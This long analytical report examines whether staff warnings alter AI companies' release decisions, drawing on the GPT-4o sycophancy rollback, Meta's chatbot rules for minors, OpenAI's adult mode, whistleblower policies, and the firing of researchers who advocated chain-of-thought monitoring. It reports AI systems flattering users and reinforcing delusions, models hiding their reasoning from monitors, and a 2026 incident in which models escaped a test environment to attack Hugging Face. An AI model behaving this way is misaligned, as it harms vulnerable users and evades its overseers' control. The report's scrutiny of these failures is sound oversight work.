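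California's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to comply with its own framework, so in that sense the state can enforce a company's release rule. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and the law doesn't let the attorney general block a launch. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $40 billion a year in August 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), or about $1 million every 13 minutes.

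The European Union's Code of Practice requires more of the companies that sign it. They must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, give their framework to the EU's AI Office, and release a model only if its risks are acceptable by that standard. Signing is voluntary, but the code is a way to meet mandatory duties under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with OpenAI's revenue, 3% would be about $1.2 billion. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which California's attorney general can't do under SB 53. The Commission would be enforcing the AI Act rather than the company's promise, though a broken promise would be useful evidence.

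These laws have already widened what OpenAI has to consider. The framework it wrote for regulators in May 2026 covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the threshold for severe harm in its own Preparedness Framework. The new framework also names harmful manipulation as a risk again. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after launch to testing before it. It also sets no capability tiers for manipulation, so an employee worried about persuasion still has no threshold to cite.

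Companies also have a new reason to promise less, because they can't break rules they leave out of their frameworks. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, though nothing public connects the two and Anthropic gave other reasons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for stricter law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that control over AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

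For now, an employee who can show that a launch broke the company's published rules has a case to take to a regulator. The case is much harder to make if her complaint is that the rules are too weak or leave out the harm she has seen.

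## 2025 to early 2026: staff warnings about chatbot behaviour

In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers complained that a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, behaved oddly, but OpenAI's rules did not allow odd behaviour to block a launch. OpenAI released the new version and withdrew it within days. That August, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. In October, OpenAI announced an erotic "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which some of its staff opposed. The known dates in each case are enough to show whether the company changed its decision before or after the product did harm or the press found out.

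### GPT-4o's flattering update

The fault in GPT-4o was *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to please users even by flattering them or encouraging bad ideas. It came from the way OpenAI updated the model. The company had the model write answers, scored them with several *reward signals*, and adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that users tend to reward answers that agree with them, and that it thinks the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

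A year earlier, staff had complained that OpenAI tested GPT-4o too quickly. This time OpenAI ran its tests, and most of the results were good.

| Check | What it looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared test questions | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | Among the best of the candidate versions |
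| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels to use | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| A/B test | Whether a small group of real users liked the new version | They liked it and came back more often |

At OpenAI, only the safety evaluations normally blocked a launch, and they were not designed to catch a chatbot that flattered ordinary people. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although avoiding it was part of its guidelines for the model. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

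The testers' warning may have been more specific than OpenAI's review suggests. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Three employees told them that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy of this version, known internally as HH. The team thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Perhaps the staff named the problem on Slack but didn't put it in the test results that managers saw. If managers did see it, they overrode a precise warning.

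OpenAI says the evaluations and the A/B test were positive, and it had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' subjective impressions. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor way to settle the question because many users enjoy sycophancy. It could also hide rare but serious harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test with 10,000 users, for example, would include about seven such people. If the chatbot encouraged their delusions and they came back every day, the test would count their visits as a sign of satisfaction.

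OpenAI also had some reason to think that a rise in daily use could be a bad sign. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained about its flattery. One who jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal got the reply that the idea "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about a day.

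Managers heard the testers' warning before the launch and went ahead anyway, so the public reaction explains the rollback much better than the warning does. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers' doubts. If OpenAI hadn't published its longer review on 2 May, outsiders might have thought that nobody inside the company had noticed anything wrong.

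The rollback also fixed less than it seemed to. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included GG, the March version that OpenAI had just restored. Restoring an even older version would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. Users had HH for only a few days, so withdrawing it could do little for people who had been talking to other versions for months.

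### A rule that behaviour can block a launch

In its May 2025 review, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality issues, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to act on testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

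These changes closely match the testers' complaint. Testers who think a model feels wrong can now cite a rule, which the Model Behavior team could not do. But OpenAI didn't say how many testers have to object or how serious the problem has to be, so managers must still judge whether an impression is strong enough to stop a launch.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less flattering and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In October OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide to its standard tests for future models. The testers' complaint may have contributed to these improvements, but so may news stories about users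 in crisis and a wrongful-death lawsuit that a California teenager's parents filed in August.

In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on the new mental health tests than the October version of its predecessor, though still better than the August version. It released the model anyway. That was defensible given the small decline, but it shows that a worse score doesn't automatically block a launch. Whether a new model appears better or worse also depends on which earlier version it is compared with. If a company always chooses an old enough version, it can let small declines add up.

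Managers also had a commercial reason to make ChatGPT friendlier again. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily use was one of the measures that had favoured HH in April, when testers objected to it.

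The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest example of the new rule stopping a launch, because its faults included deception, which was on the 2025 list. But its test scores were poor, and Jain isn't reported to have mentioned the promise. The most demanding part of that promise was to stop a model that testers distrust even when its test scores look good, and OpenAI isn't publicly known to have done that.

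It will be even harder to give employees credit for future changes to ChatGPT's personality. In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that reinforce delusions and encourage self-harm. They want courts to order changes to how it works, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). No court has ruled yet, and OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young users. The states are using a consumer protection strategy that has won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). If OpenAI makes ChatGPT less flattering while it faces these suits, the legal pressure may have influenced that decision more than testers' warnings did.

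### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

OpenAI's testers lacked a rule against the behaviour that worried them, while Meta had written rules that allowed worrying behaviour. On 14 August 2025 Reuters published parts of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document covering Meta's AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The document allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. It also let chatbots give false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

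The document was about 200 pages long. Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had approved it, according to Fudzilla's *Meta's AI rules allowed bots to flirt with kids* (2025). That approval would have made an internal complaint very difficult. An employee who reported that a chatbot was flirting with a child could have been told that it was following company policy, perhaps by someone who had approved the policy.

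Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, according to *Meta's internal AI rules let chatbots use romantic language with minors* (2025). The examples could have been errors if reviewers approved a very long document without looking closely at each one, but then approval by several departments gave children little protection.

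Meta removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them, according to Computing's *Meta's AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors*. Senator Josh Hawley wrote that Meta had retracted them "only after Meta got CAUGHT" (Senator Hawley's office, 2025). In a letter released by his office, Senator Edward Markey, who had already written to Meta about its chatbots in September 2023, objected that the company did not revise the rules until the Reuters report made them public. Meta's account puts the change slightly earlier, but both accounts place it after Reuters began its reporting.

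Court filings later described warnings from Meta's staff about minors, and Meta later limited teenagers' access to its chatbots. Any staff warning made before August 2025 could have led Meta to change the rules in time, but the passages stayed in place until Reuters asked about them. Press exposure therefore explains the change in the rules much better than internal complaints do.

The limits on teenagers' access are a less clear case, because staff might have been working on them for some time. But Meta was also under pressure from the senators and from a wave of lawsuits over its platforms' effects on minors, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating how several companies' chatbots affect children. Any of these could have led to the same limits even if no employee had complained. The best evidence that employees' complaints made a difference would be a plan for the limits dated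 before Reuters began asking questions.

Deleting a passage from a rulebook changes what a chatbot says only if the people who train and test it apply the new rule. Outsiders have to try the product to check whether they have.

### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI's adult mode would have reversed a decision that followed an earlier staff complaint. In 2020 OpenAI supplied its technology to Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and some colleagues thought letting Replika use the model was too risky. Others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred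 developers from using its tools for adult content.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report who made that decision or why, but the decision came after the complaint and partly addressed it. Krueger told them that some of the later harm to ChatGPT's users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

In October 2025 Altman announced on X that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. He had not warned his employees, and OpenAI had introduced a council of outside wellbeing advisers only hours earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

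| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Altman announces adult mode, with a launch planned for December |
| December 2025 | Altman tells staff to concentrate on the main ChatGPT product, and the launch moves to early 2026 |
| Early January 2026 | OpenAI dismisses Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who had opposed adult mode |
| January 2026 | The outside advisers unanimously object |
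| Early March 2026 | OpenAI postpones the launch without giving a new date |
| 26 March 2026 | OpenAI says the plan is on hold indefinitely |

The advisers argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it. One adviser, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the advisers that it planned to go ahead despite their concerns.

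Employees worried about compulsive use, increasingly extreme content and users withdrawing from real relationships. OpenAI was also struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenarios that involved children or a lack of consent. Its system for estimating users' ages had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have given about 12 million of them access to erotica. OpenAI could reduce that number by treating every doubtful user as a minor, but this would shut out more adults. Some adults were already complaining that ChatGPT classified them as teenagers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

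Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice-president for product policy, had reportedly warned colleagues that safeguards against child exploitation were too weak and that ChatGPT's "adult mode" could harm users (Gadget Review, *OpenAI's X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt*). OpenAI dismissed her after a leave of absence and told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false" (Wall Street Journal, as carried by The Currency). OpenAI says her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised (Landymore, *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*).

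The public evidence doesn't settle why OpenAI dismissed her. The timing alone proves little, because someone who opposes a product can be dismissed for an unrelated reason. Her departure did not remove the opposition to the launch, since other employees and the advisers had similar objections.

The advisers objected in January, so their objections can't explain the December postponement. Shrivastava, in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*, connects that postponement with a "code red" memo in which Altman told teams to focus on the core ChatGPT experience. In March a spokesperson again said OpenAI was delaying adult mode to work on things that mattered to more users. But OpenAI also said that internal concerns and technical challenges had played a part, according to The Decoder. Companies rarely admit this, so the acknowledgement is unusually good evidence that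 the objections had an effect.

When OpenAI shelved the plan later that month, it had several other reasons to do so. Investors thought the risk to its reputation was too great for the likely profit, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Users of xAI's chatbot Grok had recently caused a scandal by creating sexual images of real people, including children. OpenAI was also having trouble training its models for the feature, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026). Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* explains that the company was dropping side projects to focus on business customers, and closed its Sora video app the same week.

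The staff and advisers probably helped to stop adult mode, but they may not have been able to do it alone. In January OpenAI knew of the advisers' objections and still intended to launch. The investors' worries and the new business strategy may have made it much easier for OpenAI to accept those objections in March. OpenAI gave up possible growth and revenue, which Altman had suggested erotica would bring, but this was a smaller sacrifice for a company that already wanted fewer side projects.

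In September, more than five months into the hold, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's restrictions on erotica remained. OpenAI has postponed adult mode without ruling it out, so the people who objected may have to make their case again.

### Whether the decision changed in time

Adult mode is the only one of the three products that a company stopped before it could harm anyone. OpenAI was still saying that adult mode would come when the press reported the advisers' objections, and it shelved the plan afterwards. OpenAI changed its decision on HH only after users complained, and Meta changed its rules only after a reporter asked about them.

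One likely reason for the difference is that adult mode had not launched, so OpenAI didn't have to take anything away from its users. It also had no A/B test showing that users loved the feature, so the people who objected were arguing against a forecast of growth, not against actual results as the Model Behavior team had been.

OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently in the two cases. In April 2025 the testers couldn't prove that HH would harm anyone, and OpenAI launched it. In March 2026 OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding on the product. An employee with a well-founded suspicion but no data is much more likely to change a launch if the company has to show that the product is safe than if she has to show that it is dangerous.

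## 2024 to 2026: reporting channels, whistleblower law and dismissals

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Much of what the public knows about warnings inside OpenAI comes from people who have left the company. Until 2024, speaking out could cost them a lot of money, because departing employees had to promise not to disparage OpenAI to keep equity they had already earned, according to The Information. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that after the news site Vox revealed these terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it was removing some of the harsher language.

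In July, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investor protection law and pays rewards to some people who report lawbreaking. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements illegally made employees give up their right to these rewards, according to Longterm Wiki. Even if the SEC upheld the whole complaint, that would not delay any model's launch or improve its safeguards. Former employees who can speak freely may embarrass a company over a bad launch, but usually only afterward.

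In June, between these two events, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They made four requests of AI companies, which TechRepublic summarises:

- don't enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company
- give employees an anonymous way to raise risks with the company, regulators or independent organisations
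- support a culture of open criticism that still protects trade secrets
- don't retaliate against whistleblowers

The signatories didn't ask for any power to delay a launch.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The letter can't have caused either, because OpenAI had opened the hotline in April and announced the committee a week before the letter appeared. But some employees may have been making the same requests privately for months.

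OpenAI and Anthropic later published reporting policies that partly met the requests. OpenAI's came out in October 2024, and Anthropic's, which is narrower, came out in December 2025. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation and says that employees may always go to the authorities, but it doesn't include the requested route to independent organisations. Meanwhile, according to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

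### Who can report, and who examines the report

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, has campaigned since July 2025 for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The Information reported that one company, which it didn't name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. The table combines AIWI's findings with OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) and surveys by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

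| Company | What it has published | Who may report | Who examines the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else working for it | The Compliance team, with subject experts |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Employees and directors, and apparently outside research partners | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
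| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's general code of conduct | Employees | Unpublished |
| Meta | Fragments, including a code of conduct | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| xAI | No policy, only survey answers | xAI employees | Unpublished |

OpenAI treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, including deliberately breaching OpenAI's AI safety rules. OpenAI investigates these reports, aims to acknowledge them within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. A safety concern is a good-faith worry that a model or product could harm someone. OpenAI reviews these concerns but says the review is "not considered a formal investigation". AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) praises the new deadlines, but they apply only to misconduct reports. OpenAI promises people who report a safety concern only that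 Compliance will tell them when the review has ended.

The review examines how managers reached a decision, not whether they were right. Suppose a tester reports that a chatbot complies with dangerous requests when a user keeps asking. If the Safety Advisory Group hasn't heard about this, Compliance can pass the complaint to the group, to senior managers or to the directors' Safety and Security Committee. If the group has already read the tester's transcripts and recommended launching anyway, Compliance can conclude that the right people have considered the problem and let the decision stand.

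Such a review could have helped at Google, where the committee that approved Bard may never have seen the reviewers' advice to block it. It would have been little help to the testers who disliked the flattering GPT-4o update, because OpenAI's managers already knew about their doubts.

OpenAI's policy doesn't require a launch to wait for the review. A complaint could still stop a release if it reached the Safety and Security Committee in time, but Compliance decides whether to send it there. AIWI found no appeal process and no direct route to the committee for an employee who disagrees with the outcome. Even the 30-day deadline for misconduct complaints would be too slow for a hurried launch. OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week, so a tester who complained on the first day might have received an update about three weeks after the release.

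OpenAI's revision dealt with some earlier criticism. In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that complaints went through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. A month later, OpenAI gave Compliance the central role in handling complaints. AIWI judged that the new policy at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, but it couldn't tell how independent Compliance was of the lawyers and executives. OpenAI told AIWI that it had started the revision before receiving the recommendations, so AIWI may not have caused these improvements.

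Internal reports at Anthropic go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who shared the final say on launches with the chief executive under the 2024 version of the company's scaling policy. A convincing report could therefore affect a launch immediately, but the officer might also be judging a decision he had helped to make. Reports about the officer himself go to Anthropic's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The 2024 version allowed these reports to go to the board.

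Employees can use Anthropic's channel only to report suspected breaches of the scaling policy, so the channel covers less when the company removes commitments from that policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so employees can no longer report a failure to pause as a breach. Other companies may have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, its staff can still raise other concerns on a general forum, or through an emergency alert system if someone may be misusing its services.

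Outsiders know much less about the other three companies. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it kept its policy private because the policy applied only to xAI employees, according to the institute's *Survey Responses* (2025). This suggests that contractors, who often test models, can't rely on the policy. The institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that the code of conduct of Alphabet, Google's parent company, covers Google DeepMind's staff. Google ranked among the bottom three in a review of the reporting systems of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. None of the five companies is known to hold back a launch automatically while someone examines a complaint.

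### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly deal with what happens to the person who reports a concern. Who receives the report determines whether anyone can then stop the model's release.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it does for the employee | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Requires an anonymous channel and forbids retaliation | The attorney general can seek a penalty but can't block a launch under this law |
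| EU AI Act and whistleblower rules | Protection since August 2026 | Protects reports of breaches of the AI Act | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nothing yet | None yet |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill from May 2025, still not law in January 2026 | Would close gaps in protection against retaliation | None |

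LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) points out that California already protected employees who reported lawbreaking to their employer or the government. But a company can release a dangerous model without breaking any law. SB 53 also lets employees warn the attorney general about potentially catastrophic dangers. It probably wouldn't cover a tester who thinks a chatbot is too flattering, or most of the staff who opposed ChatGPT's adult mode.

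Under SB 53, large developers must also give whistleblowers monthly updates, remind staff of their rights every year, and report on whistleblowing to officers and directors every quarter, according to AIWI. The quarterly report is the duty most likely to affect a release, because it reaches the directors. But a complaint made the day after a report might not appear in the next one for almost three months. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy didn't explicitly promise monthly updates or quarterly reports, though the company may provide them anyway.

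Employees in the EU have a wider choice of whom to tell. OpenAI's summary of the European rules lists job applicants, contractors and former employees among the people protected. The rules can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the company and the authorities failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. An engineer in San Francisco can't count on these terms, because OpenAI includes them only in an appendix for its European operations. According to Longterm Wiki, protection for reports about the AI Act began in August 2026. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model, so a European employee may be able to warn a regulator with power over a release.

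American federal law can discourage people from using internal channels. The Supreme Court has ruled that the main anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, don't protect people who report inside their company but not to the SEC. An engineer who uses the company hotline, as her employer encourages, may therefore have less protection than one who contacts the SEC first.

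AIWI cites research showing that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This is not the share of internal reporters who suffer retaliation. It also doesn't show that internal reporting is much riskier, because most whistleblowers try their employer first, including about three-quarters of those who received SEC awards, and a company can't retaliate over a report it doesn't know about.

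Regulators may act too late even when they take warnings seriously. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 and said the company had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*). OpenAI's models had already carried out cyberattacks by then.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They had been arguing inside the company that people should still be able to read an AI model's *chain of thought*, the working notes that some models write before they answer. These notes can reveal that a model is planning something it shouldn't. The researchers worried that new designs would let models do more thinking without writing it down.

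Their concerns reached people with authority. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, Balesni shared an outside researcher's proposal on the subject in a Slack channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Balesni said he later discussed a similar proposal of his own with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak said he complained that METR, a non-profit investigating the attack on Hugging Face, wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI isn't publicly known to have changed a model's design or a launch because of these complaints.

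On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak and suspected that the three had given secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher whose proposal Balesni had shared. Greenblatt had also helped METR with its investigation. OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, the company dismissed all three.

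OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the decisions to fire them "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It also said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. It has not publicly identified the information.

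All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt and that he first removed company secrets from his proposal. Korbak said talking to METR was part of his job (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Wang said the company told her she was dismissed for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem.

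The public evidence doesn't show which side is right. OpenAI had a plausible reason to look for a leak, and it had tolerated a lot of public criticism from these researchers. On 11 September, Korbak wrote on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Three days before the dismissals, OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, so its managers were still willing to act on some warnings. But the three had been pressing OpenAI to work more openly with outside safety groups, and nobody outside the company can check its reasons for dismissing them.

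OpenAI's reporting policy would give little protection to an employee who consulted an outside expert without permission. It protects reports to regulators, police and legislators, but METR and Redwood Research, Greenblatt's employer at the time, are private non-profits. The policy also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The "Right to Warn" signatories had asked for an approved way to contact independent organisations, which might have clarified what the researchers could share and how.

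In a similar dispute in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

In a letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three researchers wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak said colleagues had told him so. This is plausible, but it comes second-hand from people in a dispute with the company. Some AI employees were already nervous about reporting channels before the dismissals. One person told AIWI in an anonymous survey that using the channels would probably lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than open retaliation. To find out whether the dismissals made staff more afraid, researchers would need to know how many concerns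 employees raised before and after 1 October, and how many were anonymous.

### The missing numbers

According to AIWI, no leading AI company publishes how many safety complaints it receives, how many it upholds or what it does about them. Anthropic once informally gave METR some information about how its reporting channel was used, and has promised to monitor how well its policy works, but it hasn't committed to publishing regular figures. By comparison, a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

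Without such figures, nobody outside these companies can say how often an internal complaint changes a launch, or whether it happens more often now than in 2024. Outsiders also can't tell a company with few problems from one whose staff are afraid to report them. The research on company hotlines suggests a high number of reports can be a good sign.

Totals could still mislead people. If one company receives five complaints in a year and upholds four, while another of the same size receives 50 and upholds 20, the first company's 80% rate looks twice as good as the second's 40%. But the second company found five times as many real problems. Its employees may be more willing to report a suspicion before they can prove it, when a warning is most useful.

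AIWI suggests publishing the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and the share of whistleblowers who later leave. These figures would help show whether employees can speak safely, but not whether their warnings affect releases. A company could uphold a complaint about a dangerous model, improve its staff training in response, and still launch the model on the planned day. To show whether complaints affect releases, it would also have to publish how many concerned a model about to launch, and how many of those launches it then delayed, restricted or cancelled. Companies covered by SB 53 already have to report on whistleblowing to their directors every quarter, so adding this information shouldn't be difficult.

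## 2026: OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face breach

Without such figures, outsiders have to judge from individual cases. OpenAI's record in 2026 is one of the most complete, because journalists saw some of the staff's warnings and the company published dates for most of its decisions.

### The emails about monitoring

Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed executives about poor monitoring. The executives put the release schedule first, and the employees say no new security protocols followed, according to DT Next.

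The New York Times saw messages from the exchange, but the claim that nothing changed comes from the two workers, who spoke anonymously. The newspaper is also suing OpenAI over copyright. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, though it recognised "a need to move faster". The Times doesn't report that he disputed the emails.

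OpenAI's own account from August doesn't mention the emails, but it supports the employees on the main point by describing the kind of monitoring gap the emails were about. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused its monitoring on its staff's use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every training run, or every other use of a model that could operate tools.

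OpenAI knew how to fill that gap. In July, it described a monitor for long sessions in which its staff used an internal model. The monitor could pause a session and alert the employee, who could resume it if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. Extending this kind of monitoring to tests would have taken computing power and perhaps time, which the executives didn't want to use.

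The complaint reached people who could have acted on it, and they answered it while the tests still had to be done. It therefore passed the order test, but if the employees are right, it didn't change anything.

They told the Times that other workers had also raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company dismissed them or acted too slowly. Some outsiders describe similar treatment. In September, two months after the breach, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private chats on a compromised device. One of them, Patrick Wardle, said the report stalled in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted friends at the company and its security chief, Dane Stuckey. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. Pusateri said the company took immediate action on such reports.

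### From the breach to the restart

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The models ran without their usual guardrails because OpenAI expected the environment to contain them, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains.

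| Date in 2026 | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Complaint | Two employees email executives about poor monitoring during tests |
| July | Incident | OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face and four other services |
| Right after the breach | Decision | OpenAI halts research runs in which frontier models can execute code or use tools that reach the internet |
| 7 August | Test finding | OpenAI concludes that its next model, Astra, may have critical cyber capabilities |
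| 7 August | Decision | OpenAI slows Astra's release |
| By 18 August | Decision | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks and puts its largest planned run on hold |
| 3 September | Decision | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra but restricts its strongest cyber functions |
| 20 September | Incident | A model in training gains limited internet access |
| 20 September to 1 October | Decision | OpenAI halts training of its most capable models for 11 days |
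| 28 September | Decision | OpenAI confirms that it won't release GPT-6.1 Astra |

Astra had played no part in the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI slowed the model's release because early tests suggested it might reach the highest danger level in the company's Preparedness Framework.

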